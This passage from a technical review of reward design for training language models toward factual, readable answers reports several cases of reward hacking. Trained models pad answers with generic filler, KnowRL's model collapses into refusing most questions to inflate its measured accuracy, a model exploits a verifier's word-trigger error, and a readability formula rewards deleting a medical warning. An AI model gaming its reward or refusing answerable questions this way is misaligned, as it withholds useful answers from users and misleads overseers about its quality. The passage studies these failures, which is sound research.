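If the filler causes the judge to reject the answer, the policy loses 0.1 in reward. Padding therefore increases the total reward at λ = 0.1 but decreases it at 0.01, and the break-even point is about 0.06. This fits the ablation, where the win rate falls below 50% at λ = 0.1.

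The judge protects against filler less than this calculation suggests, because filler doesn't always change the verdict. If filler lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 40%, the average reward from the judge falls by only 0.02, and if the judge would reject the answer anyway, it doesn't fall at all. Filler also raises the accuracy term more for an inaccurate answer than for an accurate one. If only 10 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, adding 20 true claims raises the accuracy term by 0.26, which outweighs the judge's 0.1 even without a detail term.

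This implies that the model should pad most on subjects it knows least about, which the results only partly support. On Factory, a set of hard questions where the original model's precision was 22%, the main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. Its win rate there was 47.1%, the only one of the six win rates below 50%. On biographies, the original model's precision was almost as low, at 26%, but the main model's win rate was 59.8%.

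### Changing the weights

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had already shown how much a single weight can change a model's answers. Their model, T5-large, answered ambiguous questions from passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked the errors in its answers, and the researchers trained three reward models on these marks:

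- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, depending on whether it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, depending on whether the passages support it.
- The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer.

The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Wu and colleagues then changed only the weight on relevance. The table gives the reward models' assessments on the test set.

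| Weight on relevance | Relevant parts (%) | Factual sentences (%) | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7 | 76.0 | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 | 86.0 | 0.24 | 110 |

The reward for a single sentence helps explain the change in length. A true sentence with two parts, both irrelevant, earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice. Its total is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2, so, leaving completeness aside, adding the sentence increases the reward only at the lowest weight. A weight's influence therefore depends on both its size and how often its score applies. Relevance has a lower standard weight than factuality but usually applies more times per answer.

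Longer answers were also more factual, whereas a model that answers from memory usually makes more errors the more it writes. This is probably because the longer answers drew heavily on the passages, as Wu and colleagues found, and copied text is nearly always supported. When they removed the relevance reward altogether, the model copied large amounts of text and its answers grew to an average length of 179. When they removed the factuality reward instead, it answered without referring to the passages and made up much more.

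The reward models often made mistakes. The relevance model classified only 69.6% of sentence parts correctly and had the most trouble with background information, whose relevance is debatable. Still, judging one quality at a time seems easier than judging everything together. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. Human raters preferred the answers from training with three rewards in 30.5% of comparisons and those from training on overall preferences in 24.5%, and the rest were ties.

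### A general-quality score and a length limit

RAG-Reward, a method from 2025, also combines several rewards, which Wang and colleagues describe as a way of balancing answer quality and coverage. A more detailed example comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, who train models that answer from memory. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the starting model and check the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, after filtering, become a checklist of about eleven items. The reward then has three factual terms, with weights that add up to 1:

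- Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly.
- Checklist precision is the share of items it gets right among those it addresses.
- Truthfulness is the average score its claims receive from a model trained to predict, without searching, whether a claim is true.

Three other terms concern the form of the answer. A small preference model, trained to predict which answers people like, scores general quality, including readability, and its score has a weight of 0.1. A badly formatted response loses 1 point. The length penalty is zero up to 850 tokens, then grows steadily to 1 at 2,048 tokens.

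RioRAG's length term multiplies the coverage score, whereas this penalty is subtracted from the total. With a weight of 1/4 on recall, one more checklist item adds about 0.023, which offsets the penalty for only 27 tokens beyond the limit. The limit therefore works almost like a hard cap. During training, the 14-billion-parameter model's responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 and then levelled off.

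The next table shows that model's results with different weights. On LongWiki, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia topics, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. For the win rates, GPT-4.1 compared the answers on LongFact and Factory with the starting model's answers.

| Weights on recall, checklist precision and truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
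|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1 | 43.5 | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4 | 67.9 | 49.2 | 22.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most precise answers, but they were also the least popular. Although the reward still included the general-quality score, this did not prevent the decline in popularity, likely in part because the score had a low weight. During training in the main run, the score rose from about 0.1 to 0.8, which added only 0.07 to the reward.

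These win rates can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' 54.4% because the opponent here is easier to beat: a base model not trained to follow instructions and given only ten examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model without the general-quality score, relying on the KL penalty to keep its answers readable. It beat its starting model 97.6% of the time on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory. A separate quality score may therefore be unnecessary if the starting model already writes well and the penalty keeps the policy close to it.

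### Making one score a condition for another

When a reward adds up scores for different qualities, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. The answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" that turned to immigration law shows the risk. Suppose, with invented counts and λ set to 0.01, that 30 of its 31 claims are supported but the judge rejects it. A second answer stays with Wildes himself and has 8 supported claims out of 12, and the judge approves it.

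| | Accuracy and detail | Weighted sum, μ = 0.1 | Counts only if the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration law | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Leon Wildes | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The sum ranks the digression first. Reversing the order by raising μ would require a value above 0.33, which would give the judge's tendencies more influence over every other answer. Making approval a condition also reverses the order, without changing the other weights.

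Several of the methods above already make one part of the reward conditional on another. Zhang and colleagues give no credit for supporting evidence unless the final answer is correct, and GRACE scores the content of an answer only if the model was right to answer at all.

However, a condition, like the binary reward, can leave GRPO without a training signal. If a policy beats the original model half the time, 6% of groups of four answers contain no approved answer. If it wins only 20% of the time, 41% of groups contain none. A condition also relies entirely on the score behind it, so an unreliable judge would remove the reward from many good answers. Conditions seem best suited to qualities that a program can check reliably and that the policy already achieves fairly often.

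*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence on how to combine scores. The researchers trained small models to write a short explanation before answering a question, using scores for plausibility, variety of wording, support for the right answer, and correctness of the final answer. Their algorithm sorts sampled texts into groups by score, labels each group, and trains the model to write text that fits a given label, whereas GRPO uses advantages. After training, the researchers ask the model for text that fits the best label.

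| Way of combining the scores | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on examples) | 66.3 |
| Keep only texts that pass a threshold on every score | 65.7 |
| Multiply the scores and use one label | 66.9 |
| One label per score, all from the start | 68.9 |
| One label per score, introduced one after another | 69.0 |

The numbers are averages of the paper's overall measure, which combines all four qualities. Multiplying the scores improved results only slightly, and using thresholds gave worse results than using no reward. In a product, as with a condition, one bad score can cancel all the others, and a threshold discards texts that are good in most respects. Keeping the scores separate preserved the information that these methods lose. The threshold version also used ordinary fine-tuning, which may partly explain its poor result.

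### Training for one quality at a time

In that experiment, introducing the scores in sequence made almost no difference on average. It mattered more for Zhou and colleagues' search agent, which lost most of its gain in accuracy when they rewarded discussion of the search results from the start.

*FoRAG* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write long answers from web pages in two stages, first for coherence and then for factuality. In the first stage, the model learns from GPT-4's answers to choose a pattern such as "cause and effect" or "compare and contrast", write an outline, and expand it into an answer. The second stage uses PPO with a reward for factuality only. A language model splits each sentence of an answer into smaller claims and checks them against the retrieved text, and a reward model learns to predict the resulting scores.

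The results below are for Llama-2-7B on 272 English questions. GPT-4 rated coherence and checked the facts.

| Training | Coherent answers (%) | Factually consistent answers (%) | Factually consistent sentences (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 52.2 | 87.5 | 97.3 | 186 |
| Ordinary examples, then factuality | 53.7 | 89.7 | 98.2 | 189 |
| Outlined examples | 98.2 | 79.8 | 97.7 | 424 |
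| Outlined examples, then factuality | 98.9 | 89.0 | 98.9 | 447 |

The first stage nearly doubled the share of coherent answers but lowered the share of factually consistent ones by almost eight percentage points. Answer length can explain this drop. If each sentence is consistent 97.5% of the time, a five-sentence answer is fully consistent 88% of the time and a ten-sentence answer 78% of the time. The second stage restored most of the lost consistency without reducing coherence.

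Length can't be the whole explanation. On a set of Chinese questions, the first stage made answers only about 10% longer and raised the share of consistent sentences, but the share of fully consistent answers fell from 80.9% to 65.8%. The remaining errors must have been spread over more answers.

Most of the gain in coherence came from the examples rather than the outlines. When Cai, Sun and colleagues trained on the same answers without the outline step, 97.8% of the English answers were coherent, compared with 98.2% with it. The outline step helped more in Chinese, where it raised the figure from 85.4% to 91.0%. GPT-4 rated the answers and also wrote the examples that the model imitated, so its ratings may have favored their style, though they agreed with human ratings of coherence on 91.5% of a Chinese sample.

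Training in separate stages avoids having to choose a weight between coherence and factuality. But the second reward does not preserve what the model learned in the first stage, so this is left to the KL penalty. The order of the stages can also cause problems. For example, Ground-GRPO's first stage apparently taught one model never to refuse to answer.

### Scoring coherence

Factuality rewards can make a model's writing worse. Ramnath and colleagues rewarded explanations only for factual correctness, as judged by a larger model. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, since repeating a true sentence is an easy way to stay accurate.

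They then added their score for variety of wording. It takes the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct, does the same for sequences of three and four words, and multiplies the three shares. For the repeated sentence about the snow leopard, the result is

$$\frac{6}{11}\times\frac{6}{10}\times\frac{6}{9}\approx 0.22$$

The sentence on its own would score 1. With both rewards, the model stopped repeating itself but began to leave its explanations unfinished. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia but didn't mention how hot Venus is. The definition is accurate and repeats nothing, so it scores well on both rewards.

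A learned coherence model can capture more than repetition. *Learning as Conversation* (Cai, Wan and colleagues, 2022) trained a chatbot to teach people the contents of a passage through conversation. One reward measured how much of the passage's wording the conversation had covered. The other, for coherence, came from a classifier trained on human conversations to distinguish the real next reply from later replies in the same conversation.

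The table gives results on news articles. People who had talked to the chatbots rated coherence and readability from 1 to 3 and overall quality from 0 to 3.

| Reward | Classifier's coherence score | Human coherence rating | Human readability rating | Human overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 2.28 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 0.25 | 2.14 | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Coherence | 0.85 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 1.93 |
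| Both | 0.60 | 2.57 | 2.71 | 2.53 |

Training on coherence alone raised the classifier's score greatly but the human rating only slightly, and it produced the least readable text. People found the chatbot trained on both rewards more coherent, although its classifier score was much lower. Past a certain point, training on coherence alone was apparently raising the classifier's score without making the text more coherent to readers.

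Their example about Concorde shows how each reward fails on its own. The passage gives the aircraft's top speed as over twice the speed of sound, at Mach 2.04. When a user asked what the plane was famous for, the chatbot trained on coverage copied a sentence about when Concorde entered service. The one trained on coherence replied that it was famous for "the speed of sound at Mach 2.04", which addresses the question but garbles the fact. The chatbot trained on both rewards gave the correct reason and speed.

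A judge model can also rate coherence directly. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses prompts to get a single rating from 1 to 5 for both readability (the text is clear and easy to understand) and coherence (it is logical and orderly). If used as a reward, this rating wouldn't distinguish a clear text in the wrong order from a well-ordered one full of jargon.

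### Plain wording and lost information

Readability formulas are much cheaper than judge models. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RepQA*, used it to train models to answer patients' questions in plain language. Their reward is

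$$r=-\big(\alpha\,|\text{grade}-6|+\beta\,\rho+\gamma\,\nu\big)$$

where ρ is the percentage of words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms, and ν is 1 for a trivial response and 0 otherwise. The constants α, β and γ are weights, with no connection to the β of the KL penalty. The reward is highest for text at grade 6 with no medical terms.

Three models were trained with GRPO and with a variant that distributes the reward over an answer's tokens according to where medical terms occur. The variant had the larger effect, lowering the answers' grade level by 41.4% on average and their share of medical terms by 73.3%.

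Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy by giving each answer to another model, which used it to answer a multiple-choice question. Accuracy often fell after training, especially for requests for advice and facts. In one case, the original model listed several classes of cholesterol drug, but the trained model named only statins and merged the others into one vague sentence. In another, the trained model listed craving as the only sign of alcohol use disorder.

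The formula itself creates some of this pressure. Here are three versions of an invented piece of advice:

| Text | Grade | Distance from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults can safely take this medicine at breakfast, but people with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Most adults can safely take this medicine at breakfast. | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Most adults can safely take this medicine at breakfast. People with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. | 5.6 | 0.4 |

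Deleting the warning improves the grade slightly more than splitting the sentence does. The difference is larger if "kidney" is on the list of medical terms.

The reward in this experiment measured only readability, not accuracy or completeness, so the results don't show that plain wording necessarily reduces accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also asked 25 existing models to write at grade 6 without medical terms. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote at grades 3 to 5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at grades 8 to 9, but their accuracy differed by about two points or less in each of four question categories. Adding a term for coverage of required points to the readability reward might therefore avoid much of the loss, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

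Human editors follow more specific rules. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence with plain-language summaries. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), which describes a system for simplifying biomedical text, lists the conventions for these summaries. Writers replace medical jargon with everyday words and remove statistical details in parentheses, such as confidence intervals and p-values, but keep important numbers, such as the numbers of participants and studies. A rubric could include rules like these, but a readability formula can't apply them because it doesn't distinguish a p-value from a warning.

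The same system uses an entailment model to check each simplified sentence against the source. This catches invented material but not omissions. The full advice about the medicine also supports the version without the warning, so a system that relied on this check and a readability formula would accept that version. To protect the warning, a reward would also need a list of points that the simplified text must keep.

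## Whether the reported gains hold up in independent tests

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the teams that designed the rewards. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality training methods. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then applied all five to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on each trained version. The trained models answer from memory, and retrieval is used only to check their claims.

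### The five methods

Two of the five are KnowRL and the method of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on biographies that the same model had written using retrieved documents. These biographies were more accurate than the ones it wrote from memory (a FActScore of 55.4 against 39.1), but the fine-tuned model scored only 35.7. They argue that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to state things it doesn't know. For factual requests, FLAME therefore fine-tunes the model on its own answers. It then applies DPO, with some pairs ranked by factual precision and others by instruction following.

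*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each text. It labels whole answers by F1@100 and single sentences by whether all their claims have support. F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5 for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, but almost all of this gain came from longer answers. The number of claims rose from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. At the old precision, the extra claims alone would have raised F1@100 to about 87.

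*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how consistently it responds, then adds a description of this "knowledge state" to the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus between −2 and +2 that depends on the state. Every answer to a question gets the same bonus because the state belongs to the question. By this formula, the bonus can't favour one answer over another, and a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. In the full system, a separate model then revises the answer using retrieved passages, which adds about half a point of precision for Llama-3-8B.

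### Results in the original setups

None of the five methods reproduced in full.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography FActScore over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, gain in F1@100, released Llama-3-8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, gain in F1@100, Gemma model retrained | +24.8 | −2.6 |
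| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy, released model | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FactGRPO, precision on factual requests | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| FAITH, gain in precision from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures have plausible causes other than the methods themselves. The FactAlign retraining left out the general preference data that the original mixed in, and Huang and Chen had also lost their gain when they left it out. FLAME's code and reward models were not released, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes. They also ran FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training.

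KnowRL's score reproduced, but it measures accuracy only on the questions that the model attempts. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model declined to answer 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its accuracy nearly tripled because it attempted far fewer questions.

### KnowRL's collapse into refusals

KnowRL fine-tunes a model on examples before reinforcement learning. The released code sets a learning rate ten times higher than the one in the paper. Amatya and colleagues tried both rates, with and without the fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of refusals during training.

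| Training run | First fifth | Third fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning first, paper's settings | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No fine-tuning, paper's settings | 7.2 | 33.7 | 96.8 |
| Fine-tuning first, released settings | 0.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| No fine-tuning, released settings | 65.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

They also found a formatting error in the code that left about two fifths of responses with no facts to check. Fixing it didn't prevent the collapse.

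Under this reward scheme, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. The stable run ended with an average reward of about −0.64, although refusing every question would have earned at least 0, even in the wrong format. It probably avoided the collapse only because training had not yet moved it towards refusal.

### Five methods on one model

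For the common test, Amatya and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, 817 from TruthfulQA, and two sets of requests for long answers, one asking for about 490 biographies and the other consisting of 250 factual requests called Alpaca-Fact. They used VeriScore to check the long answers against web search results. The last column counts a supported claim only if it is relevant to the request. All figures except the number of claims are percentages.

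| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1@K, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
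| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 3.6 |

Only two improvements over the original model were statistically significant. FAITH's precision was higher when irrelevant claims were excluded, but its biographies were about three words long. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points of F1@K on relevant claims in biographies, but this gain is not significant if K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, is 23 instead of 20.

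FactGRPO's gain may not come from its reward. When all claims are counted, F1@K rose from 37.0 for the original model to 39.4 after fine-tuning on examples, then fell to 38.3 after reinforcement learning. The large losses on TruthfulQA may not come from the rewards either. After fine-tuning alone, the FactGRPO model already scored 23.6% and the FAITH model 16.5%. Reinforcement learning hardly changed either score, perhaps because there was so little of it.

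### Filler, format and brevity

FactGRPO's reward gives full credit to filler claims. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one trained model replied that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the accuracy term. It came from a first run that omitted the relevance term by mistake, but that term is worth at most 0.1, so including it would have changed little. A second run with the term behaved almost identically.

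However, the tests don't show that training increased the amount of filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, which is at the low end for methods that give long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its count of supported claims by 1.1 per biography, compared with 1.4 for the original model. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO's count fell slightly more than the original model's, by 4.4 compared with 4.0. The reward clearly favours filler, but 400 training steps may have been too few for the policy to exploit it.

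Two of KnowRL's rewards depend too much on format. The fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which an ordinary question doesn't supply, and the format check requires markers that the trained model never wrote on open-ended requests. That leaves only the reward that judges the answer, which suits short questions. The trained model's biographies became longer and less precise.

Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FactGRPO's answers scored highest under FactGRPO's reward, but only because that reward gives −1 to any answer without the required layout, and all the other models' answers lacked it. FLAME's factuality reward scored the original model's answers higher than FLAME's answers.

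FAITH produces very short answers, probably mainly because its fine-tuning data consists of short reference answers. Biographies shrank from 274 words to three during fine-tuning and stayed at three after PPO. The correctness check may also contribute, since it accepts an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it, so a fragment can pass.

### How the measurement changes the scores

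Several choices in the evaluation move the scores more than most of the training methods do.

| Change in the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 for biographies | The original model's F1@K falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
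| Use a different judge model | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA verdicts change |
| Extract the claims a second time | Fewer than half of the answers yield an identical list |

The precision figures exclude FAITH's very short answers. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact depends mainly on how answers without any claims are scored. It is 10.1% if they are given a precision of 0 and 78.1% if they are left out.

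Changing the evaluation can also change how the methods rank. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had the highest precision, 62.4%, when all supported claims counted. When only relevant supported claims counted, its precision was 47.1%, tied with KnowRL's for the lowest among the methods that give long answers. On biographies, FactGRPO and FLAME moved from below the original model to above it when Wikipedia was the evidence.

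Huang and Chen found that replacing Google with Wikipedia made little difference, but they searched all of Wikipedia, whereas Amatya and colleagues used only the article about the person. A single article omits many true facts, and it supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. When Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign's released model against a full Wikipedia index, its gain was 3.1 points, close to the 2.7 they measured with web search.

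### What verifier errors do to a reward

To check VeriScore, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They judged that 24 of these were not claims, and VeriScore sometimes extracts items such as bare song titles. Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The relevance filter was similarly right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in precision from filtering are probably overstated.

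Of 100 biography claims from the original model, VeriScore accepts about 35, of which 34 have support, and rejects about 65, of which 23 have support. Used as a reward, it would therefore wrongly reject about 40% of the 57 supported claims and wrongly accept about 2% of the 43 unsupported ones. On Alpaca-Fact, where VeriScore accepts more claims, the same calculation gives 18% and 7%. These percentages are rough estimates because the audit combined both sets of requests.

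Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, give a formula for the effect on the average reward. If a verifier wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of supported ones, independently of anything else about them, then

$$\text{measured precision}=\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\times\text{true precision}$$

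With the biography figures, the multiplier is 0.58. Two answers with true precisions of 0.80 and 0.60 would receive average scores of 0.48 and 0.37, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.12. If each answer has 20 claims and the errors are independent, the worse answer would score higher about one time in five.

The problem would be far worse for an all-or-nothing reward that requires support for every claim, since an answer with ten supported claims would pass with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The binary retrieval-augmented reward avoids this particular problem because it doesn't require support.

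Training can tolerate random errors of this size, at least in programming. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately corrupted the test results used as a reward. The peak score was 0.891 with 40% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. Each setting had essentially one run.

However, VeriScore's errors are probably systematic, because it tends to reject claims that are hard to look up. Suppose an answer makes ten true, specific claims about an obscure person and VeriScore accepts six. FactGRPO's accuracy term, S/(T+1), is then 6/11, or 0.55. An answer that makes ten true but generic claims about garden design, all of which VeriScore accepts, would score 10/11, or 0.91. The false rejections therefore give filler a larger advantage than the formula alone would.

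False acceptances are rarer here, but they can do more damage if a policy learns to cause them. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the verifier wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when the verifier made no such error. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong numbers close to the right one. Accepting only those on one side of the right answer lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results, because it pushed the model consistently in one direction. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how common the error is. The 97% figure comes from models with little training against VeriScore, so it could be much lower after a long training run.

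### How much weight the negative results can bear

The common test put the methods at several disadvantages. Amatya and colleagues trained only small sets of added parameters, called adapters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training and ran FAITH without its document-revision stage. They also ran each method only once, so they can't separate its effect from random variation between runs.

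FLAME's main idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers, but the common test reused answers from Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues themselves report that training on another model's knowledge can increase hallucination. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well FLAME works as designed.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about the discrepancies. Only FAITH's designers replied before publication. They supplied the training data for the document-revision stage and confirmed that they had lost that stage's settings for Llama-3.

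Two other teams have used a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own methods. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which used stored web pages as evidence instead of live search results, the reward removed many unsupported claims. But it left precision almost unchanged when Luo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that Chen and colleagues had used. A VeriScore reward can evidently produce large gains in precision for independent teams, but not reliably.

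### Models that read documents

For models that read documents while answering, most of the available reruns test rewards for short, correct answers. Almost all the evidence for gains from rewarding citations, coverage or grounding still comes from tests by the methods' own designers.

The most careful comparison comes from Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. They retrained four kinds of search agent on the same 9,000 questions. Search-R1's reward is exact match on the final answer. The other three methods also try to give credit for individual searches:

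- GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took from similar situations.
- Tree-GRPO branches several attempts from a shared beginning and compares the branches.
- IGPO rewards each search for making the correct answer more probable under the model.

The table gives average exact match over five question sets. The "native" format for calling the search tool is the one the model's developers trained it to use.

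| Model and search format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1's | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1's | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1's | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The simplest reward did best in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it with the strongest model but failed with the base model, perhaps because a weak model's probabilities don't reliably indicate how much a search contributed. Other rewards based on a model's own probabilities, such as CTRL-RAG's likelihood contrast, may have the same problem.

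Missing documents mattered more than the choice of reward. The copy of Wikipedia commonly used for this training lacked evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. For 866 of them, some attempts were right and others wrong, so training on about a tenth of the questions rewarded something other than finding evidence. Adding the missing documents raised the scores by two to six points. When the researchers instead removed the questions that lacked evidence, training gave about the same results with or without the added documents.

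*RLFactory* (2025) applied Search-R1's training to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which reached 48.6% on Natural Questions, compared with 47.3% for an older model with 7 billion parameters. This shows that the training works on another starting model, but it doesn't confirm the original figures.

*What Broke & Why* describes a similar agent with 4 billion parameters that at first seemed to match 7-billion-parameter models. That result came from a small validation set, and larger tests of 500 questions corrected it. At an accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about seven percentage points with 50 questions and about two with 500. Picking the best of many checkpoints on a small set makes the result even less reliable, because the chosen checkpoint often scored highest only by chance.

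## Whether a higher reward means a more useful answer

Even a gain that holds up in every independent test shows only that a score went up. The answers may be no more useful, for any of three reasons.

Suppose a pregnant person has read that fish oil contains vitamin A and asks whether it is safe to take daily. Ordinary fish oil contains very little. Cod liver oil, which shops often sell on the same shelf, contains a lot, and high doses of vitamin A can harm a developing baby. A good answer would therefore warn against cod liver oil.

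| Gap | How it could affect the answer |
|---|---|
| The score mismeasures its target | The answer includes the warning, but the search results don't mention cod liver oil, so the verifier rejects a true claim. |
| The target omits something the reader needs | The answer states only that ordinary fish oil contains little vitamin A. A perfect verifier gives it full marks, and the reader buys cod liver oil. |
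| What the reader prefers differs from what serves them | The reader chooses a long, reassuring answer with eight links to supplement sellers over a short one with the warning and a single link to a health agency. |

Designers can look for measurement errors by auditing the verifier, and for omissions by asking experts what an answer should contain. User votes may help with both problems, since users know what they wanted to find out, but a vote can only reflect what the user notices. Somebody who has never heard of the problem with cod liver oil won't notice that the warning is missing.

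### What users vote for

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a public website where a user could ask any question, get answers from two anonymous models with web search, and pick the better one. In seven weeks the site gathered 24,069 conversations with 11,650 users in 136 countries, and 12,652 votes on 13 models. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a simple fact, and the rest called for things like recommendations, analysis or guidance.

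To find out which features go with winning, the researchers fitted a model of the form

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma z\big)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $z$ is the normalized difference between the answers in some feature, and σ is the logistic function. A positive γ means that users tended to choose the answer with more of that feature.

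| Feature | Coefficient γ |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 |
| Number of cited sources | 0.21 |
| Claims whose citation supports them | 0.29 |
| Claims whose citation is irrelevant | 0.27 |
| Claims that their citation contradicts | Not significant |

If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with more citations has about a 57% chance of winning, rather than 50%, when the normalized difference in citations is one unit. This is true whether the extra citations support their claims or are irrelevant.

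For the last three rows, a language model read the cited pages in about 800 conversations and classified each citation. Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. Answers with more cited claims also tend to be longer, and users favored length, so part of both coefficients may reflect a preference for long answers. Many of the irrelevant citations were close to relevant, such as a loosely related page or an inference that went slightly beyond the source, and a user could miss the problem even after clicking. The result is good evidence that users barely penalize poor support when they vote, but weaker evidence that adding irrelevant citations would win votes.

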